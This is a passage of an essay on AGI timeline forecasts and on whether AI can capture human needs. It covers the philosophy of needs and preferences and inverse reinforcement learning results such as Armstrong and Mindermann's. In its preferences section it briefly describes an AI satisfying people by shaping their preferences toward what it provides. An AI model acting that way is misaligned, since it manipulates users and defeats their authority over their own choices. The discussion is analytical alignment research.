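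In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires one system to pass all four tests. The wording Matuschak reproduces rules out specialised programs "cobbled together" and requires the system to be able to explain, for example, its reasoning on an exam question. A newer model could probably repeat the three older results, so the game is the main obstacle. It runs in real time, and a model that reasons for a minute before each move would soon lose.

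The question about the "first general AI system" is harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it, score highly across a wide range of exam subjects, and correctly solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. A credible statement by the developers that their system meets all these conditions would settle the question. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't qualify, because he mentioned none of the conditions.

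Neither question had resolved by late July 2026, when the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the other. The 2028 date seems late, given that a system may already meet every condition except the video game, but forecasters may doubt that anyone will bother to run the exact test. Another flaw in the weak version is that a developer could meet its conditions by training a single model on all four tasks, without making it good at much else.

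### The clause that would have needed a verdict

For several years, a clause in their contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft a financial reason to settle whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once AGI arrived, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, but OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when AGI had arrived. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed that AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a very popular narrow product might pass this test.

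In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products until 2032 either way. The announcement didn't include the names of the panel's members or the test they would apply.

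The panel seems to have disappeared within six months. A joint statement in February 2026 said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce AGI. No outside body was responsible for checking Brockman's claim when he welcomed the AGI era that September.

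### What the surveys asked

Survey results depend heavily on the question. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. It didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so a respondent who expected it within five years through some new method could still be among the 76%.

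AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may not represent the whole sample. About 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. They may be right, but people with that view will naturally doubt that larger neural networks are enough.

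The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The benchmark is professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs.

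The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 on the same assumption. The widely quoted 2050 date therefore excludes the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance of it happening by 2050 if it happens this century gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

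The wording has two other problems. A footnote describes AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it isn't clear which version respondents had in mind. Respondents also had to predict what the panel will agree on, which may lag behind what AI can do. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already corrected an earlier report after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

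### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the main result of the group's 2023 survey, a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the answer was 2116.

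| What has to exist | Who answered, and when | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | 2032 |
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
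| Every occupation fully automatable | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

Different people answered these questions at different times, so the definitions explain only part of the spread in their answers. Comparisons within one group are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, two decades before they expected AGI. Their definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a single profession that proved hard to automate could delay AGI for years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 on this definition could agree with Chen and colleagues about everything current models can do, because the *Nature* article requires only the breadth and depth of an individual person.

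The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is harder to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests respondents might have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or might not have thought carefully about the questions. The second explanation seems likely for at least some respondents, because the survey asked whether machines could do the jobs, not whether anyone would want them to. If rewording a question can move the answer by decades, the exact year in any of these surveys means little.

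### Who has been wrong, and in which direction

People who sell AI have a reason to announce AGI early. In 2024, Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly bet against this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk's date passed without such a system, and even Chen and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, did not claim that one existed. Marcus has the opposite incentive, because he built much of his reputation on doubting generative AI. But he put his criteria in writing and let other people judge them, so his bias matters less in the bet than in his commentary.

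Panels with no obvious stake in AI have tended to underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters' general skill at prediction evidently didn't make up for knowing less about the subject.

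The 2026 panel may also have underestimated progress. When its survey opened in April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The horizon had doubled every 129 days since 2023, a rate that would have given about 6 hours by December, so the experts expected progress to slow sharply. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

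This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than 2050 on the panel's definition, but we can't tell from it how much earlier. AI has improved fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical olympiad problems and METR's tasks. The panel's date for AGI depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly, and its forecasts about those could still be right or even too optimistic. Forecasters who follow the field full-time also keep changing their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

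## Arguments about whether human needs can be captured at all

Forecasts about AGI concern what machines will be able to do. Whether a machine could capture everything a person needs from software also depends on what those needs are like.

### Needs and wants

In *Necessity and desire* (1984), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people tend to treat a need as a more serious claim than a desire, and argued that only some needs deserve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains his three categories. A free volitional need serves a desire that the person could give up, as when somebody needs a particular font because she likes it. Frankfurt held that going without does her no harm if she could simply have stopped wanting the thing. A constrained volitional need serves a desire she can't get rid of, such as an addiction. A non-volitional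 need, such as a sick person's need for medicine, doesn't depend on desire. Many requests for software features are free volitional needs, while the patient with chest pain who can't get through to the clinic has a non-volitional need.

David Wiggins, in his essay "Claims of Need", sorted needs by their purpose. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for. Wiggins called such needs instrumental, because their purpose could be almost anything. Other needs, such as a baby's need for a clean nappy, are categorical. Their purpose is always to avoid harm, and the word "need" already implies this, so it would be bizarre to ask what for. Critics such as Brian Barry reply that every need is instrumental and that only the ends matter. The dispute makes little difference to software, where most needs are instrumental and "What for?" is the most useful question a developer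 can ask. If a receptionist wants online booking because the phone never stops ringing, reminder texts might work just as well.

Wiggins also pointed out that what people need depends on how the world is, not only on what they think. Suppose the receptionist lists every preference she has about the booking program and the AI agent satisfies them all. The program keeps its appointments on one old computer, and nobody has thought about a backup. If the disk fails, the clinic won't know who is coming in. The clinic needs a second copy, but that need would not appear even in a perfect record of the receptionist's thoughts. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, notes that much of what people need has never crossed their minds. He adds that people can need protection from a danger that never occurs, as with seat belts, so the clinic needs the backup even if the disk never fails.

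This gap between people's needs and their thoughts can help a machine identify what they need. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues against the common philosophical assumption that people feel their own needs and so know them in a way that nobody else can. A man's thirst may be a side effect of his medicine, and if he has a stomach injury he may need not to drink. He learns what he needs from signs, from what others tell him and by inference, much as his doctor does. If McLeod is right, an AI agent that reads the computer's error logs could know that the clinic needs a backup long before the receptionist does. McLeod's argument is mainly about biological needs such as water and sleep, though. To identify needs that depend on a person's goals, a helper must still find out what those goals are.

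It is also unclear how to count needs. Colton summarises Wiggins's account roughly as saying that you need something if you have it in every realistic future in which you escape harm. Colton objects with the case of someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt, who could survive with a large campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy. Since any of these would do, Wiggins's account implies that she needs none of them in particular, only something that will keep her warm or take her to safety. Colton finds this too narrow, because the stranded person would surely say yes if asked whether she needed the clothes. On Colton's account, she needs anything that would bring her life closer to a satisfactory level than it would otherwise be. This matches ordinary speech better, but it means that "everything a person needs from software" is not a fixed list, since each new program that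 would help the person adds an item.

A machine that identified every need correctly could still choose badly. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which they need for their health, and a library extension, which they merely want. They value the library more, and it would be odd to insist on the equipment. Frankfurt agreed that it can make good sense to sacrifice something you badly need for something you only desire. The machine therefore has to know people's preferences as well as their needs, and preferences are harder to identify than they seem.

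### Preferences that form when somebody asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one.

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The average result is what a player would gain per round over many rounds. For the safer bet, it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each of several pairs they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Somebody with a settled ranking should put the higher price on the bet she chose. Instead, 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where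 they had chosen the safer one. The opposite was rare, and 83% of the students never put the higher price on the safer bet after choosing the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. A person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, so a $16 prize leads to a high price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this explanation. Changing the possible win affected only people's prices, while changing the possible loss affected only their choices.

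The reversals persisted when people had money at stake. In a third experiment, 14 students made each decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash. After choosing the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one about 56% of the time. After choosing the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only about 11% of the time.

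People do not always correct themselves when somebody points out the contradiction. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview in which Lichtenstein questioned a student who had priced a risky bet at 550 points and a safe one at 400, but preferred to play the safe one. She had him buy the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe one and sell that back to her for 401. He had lost 149 points and held neither bet, and she could have repeated the cycle indefinitely. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent, but could not say which was wrong. Cutting his price for the risky bet to 399 would have misstated what it was worth to him, but he was also sure he would not be happier playing it than the safe one.

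If an agent asks the receptionist which of two calendars she would rather use, and then what each would be worth to the clinic, her honest answers might conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a further danger. If people form preferences partly through interacting with an AI system, the system could satisfy every preference either by respecting their choices or by teaching them to want what it provides, and its satisfaction score would be the same in both cases.

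The best reply is that these bets are unusually close. Each pair had nearly the same average result, so a helper that picked either one would have cost the student very little. No change of wording would make the receptionist prefer a program that loses appointments. The experiments are therefore evidence against a complete and exact ranking of all options, but not against firm preferences about large differences. They also don't bear on many needs, such as the clinic's need for a backup, which stays the same however anyone phrases the question. But people don't always notice when a choice is close. In the first experiment, 65% of the students never described a preference as slight, so a helper can't rely on people to say when their answers could easily change.

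### Know-how that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others, but you can't explain how you do it well enough for a stranger to do the same. If software has to follow written rules, and much of what people know can't be written as rules, then software will always miss some of it.

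Learning systems have largely overturned the argument that software can't capture what people know but can't explain. Nobody wrote down the rules for recognising a face, yet neural networks do it well because they learn from millions of examples. An AI might likewise learn to recognise which callers to a clinic need to be seen sooner, using recorded calls and each patient's outcome. Polanyi's point was about what people can put into words, but a machine can serve a person's needs by acting as that person's knowledge would direct, even if nobody can state that knowledge.

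In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from published instructions alone, and that the successful ones had been in touch with people who had already built one. He later refined the argument by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is something people could state but don't, because they are keeping it secret or assume everybody knows it. The receptionist's knowledge of the nurse's Tuesdays is an example. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as in riding a bicycle through traffic, where the rider has to know when drivers will give way and what a glance from one of them means. These customs differ between cities and change over time. Collins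 thought that people pick them up only by taking part in social life, and that nobody knew how to make a machine do so.

Language models have weakened his case, since they learned many social conventions from an enormous record of conversations. But they can learn only from what has been recorded. Brian Leiter's example was the motives that judges leave out of their opinions. A small clinic is worse documented than a court. Perhaps everyone there knows that one doctor runs late and another hates being interrupted, but no file mentions either. An agent could find out by working there for several months, if it could listen and remember what it learned. So tacit knowledge looks like a problem of access and memory, which engineers can reduce, although patients may have good reasons not to want a machine listening.

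### Whether understanding requires taking part

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that giving a machine more facts would not help if it had no way to pick out the relevant ones. A program with a rule for handling cancelled appointments also needs a way to determine when the rule applies, for instance whether a fire drill or a public holiday makes a difference. If that takes a second rule, a third is needed to determine when the second applies, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and projects already make some things in a situation stand out to them as important.

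Dreyfus's criticism of programs that stored facts and rules explicitly has held up well. Today's models do not use a list of rules to decide what is relevant. A model asked to plan a children's party will probably mention allergies without being told to. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart anticipated this reply in a 1988 essay, arguing that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a body like ours that could be injured. Current models have none of these, as far as anyone knows, yet they often generalise sensibly, so the strong form of the claim now looks doubtful.

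The weaker form of the argument is that a machine will overlook some things that matter to people because it has never had experiences like waiting on hold with a sick child. It may well do so, but people also overlook things outside their experience. A healthy 25-year-old developer may design a booking page with tiny grey text and only learn from an elderly patient why it doesn't work. He has the advantage of having been ill and knowing what worry is like, while the machine was trained on thousands of accounts by people whose lives are nothing like his. To build a good page, a developer has to know what matters to the patients, but it doesn't have to matter to him in the same way.

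The anthropologist Lucy Suchman supplied the best-known evidence that machines fail to detect what is happening around them. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she described an experiment at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Pairs of people who had never used a large photocopier tried to do copying jobs with the help of a built-in program. The program guessed which job they were doing and displayed the next instruction from a plan its designers had written. Suchman filmed the pairs and compared everything they said and did with the small part the machine could detect, such as a button press or an open cover.

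The comparison explained failures that had puzzled both users and designers. Users talked aloud about what they thought an instruction meant, looked for parts they couldn't find and sometimes pressed the correct button for the wrong reason. The machine registered only the button press and moved on to the next step, so a misunderstanding could grow unnoticed for some time. Suchman concluded that people use a plan as a resource while they act and adjust to circumstances, but the plan does not determine what they do. A program that treats behaviour as the execution of a plan will therefore misinterpret it.

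The photocopier had trouble partly because it could detect almost nothing its users did or said. A current agent can read the screen, listen to speech, ask what the user is trying to do, and abandon its plan in response to the answer. Suchman's evidence is therefore a weak guide to how such agents will perform. Her method still applies to them, because one can always ask what the person has access to that the machine doesn't. The clinic's agent, for example, would not see the queue at the desk or the look on a patient's face, and neither would a human consultant who advised the clinic by email.

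### Values without a common scale

Some choices are hard even for a person who knows everything relevant about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not consider them equally good.

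The philosopher Ruth Chang has defended an argument that such cases are real. Suppose the receptionist compares design A, in which patients book for themselves in seconds, with design B, in which they talk to her and she notices who sounds unwell. She can't say that either is better. Now the supplier takes $5 off the price of A. The cheaper version, A⁺, is clearly better than A, but she still can't say that it is better than B. If A and B had been exactly equal, the discount would have tipped the balance. A reward function gives every option a number $u$, and numbers always behave as follows:

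$$u(A) = u(B) \ \text{ and } \ u(A^{+}) > u(A) \ \Rightarrow \ u(A^{+}) > u(B)$$

Any single set of numbers therefore misrepresents her. Chang describes A and B as "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

A sceptic can answer that the receptionist does have a ranking, and that more thought might reveal that she values the conversations more. This is surely true of some hard choices, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences do have such gaps. They also point out that AI systems don't have to score each option with a single number. A system can score speed and human contact separately, or give each option a range, and leave the two designs unranked. Such a system couldn't tell her which design is better, but if neither is, it would have described her preferences correctly and in full. Chang thinks that people can settle such a choice by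 committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason in its favour. The machine couldn't find that reason before the receptionist committed herself, because it wouldn't exist yet.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes choices that change the person who makes them. Somebody who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about, so she can't choose by imagining the outcomes and comparing them. Paul argues that other parents' reports show only how things usually turn out, which may not be how they turn out for her. An AI that had studied millions of parents could probably predict this much better than her friends could. But even a perfect prediction that she would be glad afterwards wouldn't settle whether she should go by her present preferences or her future ones.

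Software rarely changes people as much as having a child does, but it can change them a little. After a year of online booking, most of the receptionist's remaining calls may be from worried patients, and she may come to see reassuring them as the best part of her job. The agent could not have learned to protect those calls from what she wanted when she asked for the program.

### Norms for a role, or better-informed preferences

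For reasons like these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Most work in the field treats preferences as basic and tries to satisfy them. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, such as honesty, health or beauty, and that an AI should model that process. In their account, a person evaluates her options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. An AI that models why she preferred one program is more likely to predict what she will think of the next.

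When a person's preferences conflict, change or don't cover a case, the paper proposes that an AI follow norms suited to its role. A general assistant should act like a good human assistant, admitting that it is unsure what the person wants. In a hard choice, it should help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It should also let the person's values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people's interests. Under these norms, the receptionist's agent would keep a slot free for a patient who falls ill that morning, even if the receptionist had asked only for a full calendar.

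Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think companies already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The people comparing answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, which are standards for an assistant, rather than which they would enjoy more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward function is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are content to trade price against quality.

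The main alternative is to keep preferences as the target but correct them, so that an AI does what the person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. This handles many of the cases where people want something other than what they need. A receptionist who had seen the call records might have asked for reminder texts, and one who understood disks would have asked for a backup. It also leaves the final authority with the person, which matters to anyone who sides with Griffin's scholars. Corrected preferences are difficult to work out, partly because it's impossible to tell from behaviour alone which choices were mistakes, but that doesn't make them the wrong target.

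Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but object that some preferences change for reasons other than new information. People get used to bad conditions and stop wanting better ones, or they deliberately take up a new way of life. Their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by correcting for ignorance. The student with the two bets is a smaller example. He had all the facts and an expert to explain his inconsistency, but he still had no corrected preference to report.

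A good reply in defence of the preference-based view is that norms have to come from somewhere. The paper proposes that everyone affected negotiate and agree on the norms for each kind of AI system, and people will presumably agree to the ones they prefer after reflection. It accepts that one of its proposed rules, a veto for copyright holders over the copying of their work, might be what everyone would prefer once they understood the costs and benefits. It also says that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. For most software, then, the two views lead to nearly the same behaviour. They differ when a person's informed preferences conflict or don't settle the matter. In those cases, the paper's advice to lay out the options and let the person choose seems better than guessing what an ideal version of that person would say.

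### Which kinds of capture are impossible

Nobody can write down in advance everything a person will want. If the receptionist will form a preference only when someone asks, or will settle a hard choice only by committing to one side, the answer doesn't exist yet, and even a more intelligent machine could at most predict what she will say. This is a limit in principle, but it applies equally to a human developer, her closest friend and the receptionist herself.

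People's preferences change with experience, and their needs change too, but this only means that an agent can't capture them once and for all. The philosopher David Miller counts literacy as a need in any technologically advanced society, because people there can't live a minimally decent life without it, though it is not a need everywhere. Internet access was a luxury within living memory, and many patients now need it to see a doctor. A list of needs that was complete when the agent delivered the program would gradually go out of date, but an agent that stayed in touch with the clinic could keep revising it.

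Because some knowledge is tacit and taking part in a situation matters, a helper needs access to the situation and time to learn from it. Neither point rules out capture, even in this weaker sense. A human helper often starts with an advantage, having a body and a lifetime among other people, but may know less than the machine about the patients' illnesses or the clinic's computers.

If the agent stays in touch, each question it asks or feature it suggests may influence what the receptionist wants next, which is the danger that *Constructive Alignment* describes. A human consultant can do the same to a client, but advises only a handful of clients at a time, while a single AI model may be advising millions of people and nudging them all in the same direction.

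## Mathematical results on inferring what people want

Suppose the clinic's agent does stay in touch, and records everything the receptionist does for a year. Several theorems concern how much it could then infer about what she wants. They apply to a machine of any intelligence, but they all make assumptions about people, so their relevance to her depends largely on whether those assumptions hold.

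### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function and the machine looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes inverse reinforcement learning as the reverse problem, in which the machine observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states (situations), the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. They assumed that the person's policy is optimal, meaning no other policy would earn her more reward.

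Even a complete record of her policy doesn't single out one reward function. The simplest candidate gives every outcome a reward of zero, which would mean she cares about nothing and any behaviour is optimal for her. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This convention is sensible, but the record doesn't prove it right.

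Less extreme candidates also fit. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one can add a bonus to every step without changing which policy is best, provided the bonus has the form

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The potential $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Over a whole sequence of steps, the bonuses cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The course notes *Inverse RL* show that this lowers the best achievable total reward by a fixed amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

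Suppose the receptionist gets a reward of 10 for submitting an insurance claim and nothing for reaching the halfway point. Assigning a potential of 4 to the halfway point and zero to every other state, with no discounting, produces a second reward function, which gives her 4 for reaching halfway and 6 for submitting. She loses the 4 if she goes back to the start, so she can't gain reward by repeatedly restarting claims. Both functions total 10 for a submitted claim and lead her to act the same way, so an observer couldn't tell which one is hers, however many claims they watched her complete.

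This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because a machine that adopted either function would help her finish her claims. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless too. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards may alter the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) later described all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

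A more serious problem is that behaviour in one setting may reveal little about behaviour in another. If the clinic has only one printer, the receptionist's use of it can't show which printer she would choose. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that a machine can overcome this problem if the person usually, but not always, takes the better option. By observing her in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, it can recover her reward function up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices.

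### Bad choices leave two unknowns

People also choose badly, and not only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this makes the problem much harder. They describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits, and it turns what she wants into what she does:

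$$p(R) = \pi$$

The machine observes only the policy, $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already has the complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every state, and an exact model of the environment, so further observation can't help. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. A complete record of behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

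A machine's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for a person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the record of that person's behavior.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did. They found three very short explanations of any behaviour:

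- She wants nothing, and simply has a habit of doing what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to take exactly the action she takes.
- She hates every action she takes, and always picks the one she hates most.

A program for any of these is barely longer than a program for the policy alone. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since every explanation has to generate the policy. A believable explanation of the receptionist's behavior would probably be longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable explanation is longer and give arguments for this, but they don't prove it.

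Simplicity provably can't distinguish an explanation of a person's behaviour from one with the opposite rewards. For any reward function and planner, you can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner treat the reversed rewards as the originals. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer, but everything that counted as good for the person now counts as bad for her.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, one that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Somebody could invent a language that expressed the believable explanation in a single character only if they already knew that explanation. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either.

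### Watching videos until 3 a.m.

Suppose a woman watches videos every night until she falls asleep at 3 a.m. The table shows three explanations for her behavior, with going to bed assigned a value of zero.

| Explanation | Value of another hour tonight | Effect tomorrow | Total | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | +2 | −1 | +1 | Takes the higher total |
| She lacks self-control | +2 | −3 | −1 | Takes the higher total, but counts tomorrow at half its value |
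| She chooses the opposite of what she wants | −2 | +1 | −1 | Takes the lower total |

In the first case, another hour is worth 1, so she keeps watching. In the second, it would leave her worse off, but at midnight it seems to be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she keeps watching. In the third, it is worth −1, and she chooses it because that is less than going to bed is worth. All three women produce the same record, but a helpful app should offer the first another video and encourage the other two to stop.

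If the app's designers assume that people do what is best for them apart from random mistakes, they will pick the first explanation. If they assume that people overvalue the present but otherwise choose sensibly, the second explanation is also possible, and they need more evidence to decide between the two.

Suppose they then learn that at noon she set a timer to lock the app at midnight. The woman who lacks self-control would do this, but the woman who enjoys her late nights would not. At noon, both the evening and the next day are in the future, so the woman who lacks self-control halves the value of both. Each late hour is then worth half of 2 − 3, or −0.5, and she prefers the lock. The woman in the third row would leave the app unlocked, since watching has the lower total.

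The timer doesn't prove that she has poor self-control, because the mirror image of that explanation also fits. In the mirror image, each late hour makes her 2 worse off tonight and 3 better off tomorrow. She counts later effects at half and always takes the option that looks worse. At midnight, watching looks like −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than zero, so she watches. At noon, watching that night looks like half of +1, which is better than zero, so she sets the lock. If this explanation is right, late nights are good for her and the lock harms her.

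Nobody would believe this about a real person, because we read the record assuming that people roughly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call that assumption normative. They think people must share many such assumptions, since we judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time and often agree.

Researchers can build these assumptions into a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann describe programs by Evans and colleagues that infer a person's preferences and specific biases, such as short-sightedness. Looking at how someone decides can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his manner, that he has the better cards. If an observer could see that she had worked out the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be far more likely. But if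 Alice is human, the observer would first need to know how to interpret the activity in her brain.

A language model probably acquires many normative assumptions from its training text, because novels and advice columns are full of people explaining why others do things they regret. This is consistent with the theorem, since the text contains human judgements as well as behaviour, but it makes the theorem much less of an obstacle for today's models than for a machine that only observes behaviour. A model might still misread people whose assumptions are rare in its training data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

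### Asking instead of guessing

The app could ask the woman whether she is glad she stayed up. Her answer is itself behaviour, and someone who did the opposite of what she wanted might also say the opposite of what she thinks. But this only requires assuming that people usually mean what they say, which is a much weaker assumption than that they always choose well.

Assistance games build on this idea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced them in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with probabilities for what she might want and revises them as she acts. She gains when it understands her, so she has a reason to demonstrate and explain. The machine has a reason to ask, or to wait, when a mistake would be serious.

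Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the receptionist needs design A and a 30% chance that she needs design B. The right design is worth 10 to her and the wrong one costs her 10. If the agent builds A without asking, the expected result is

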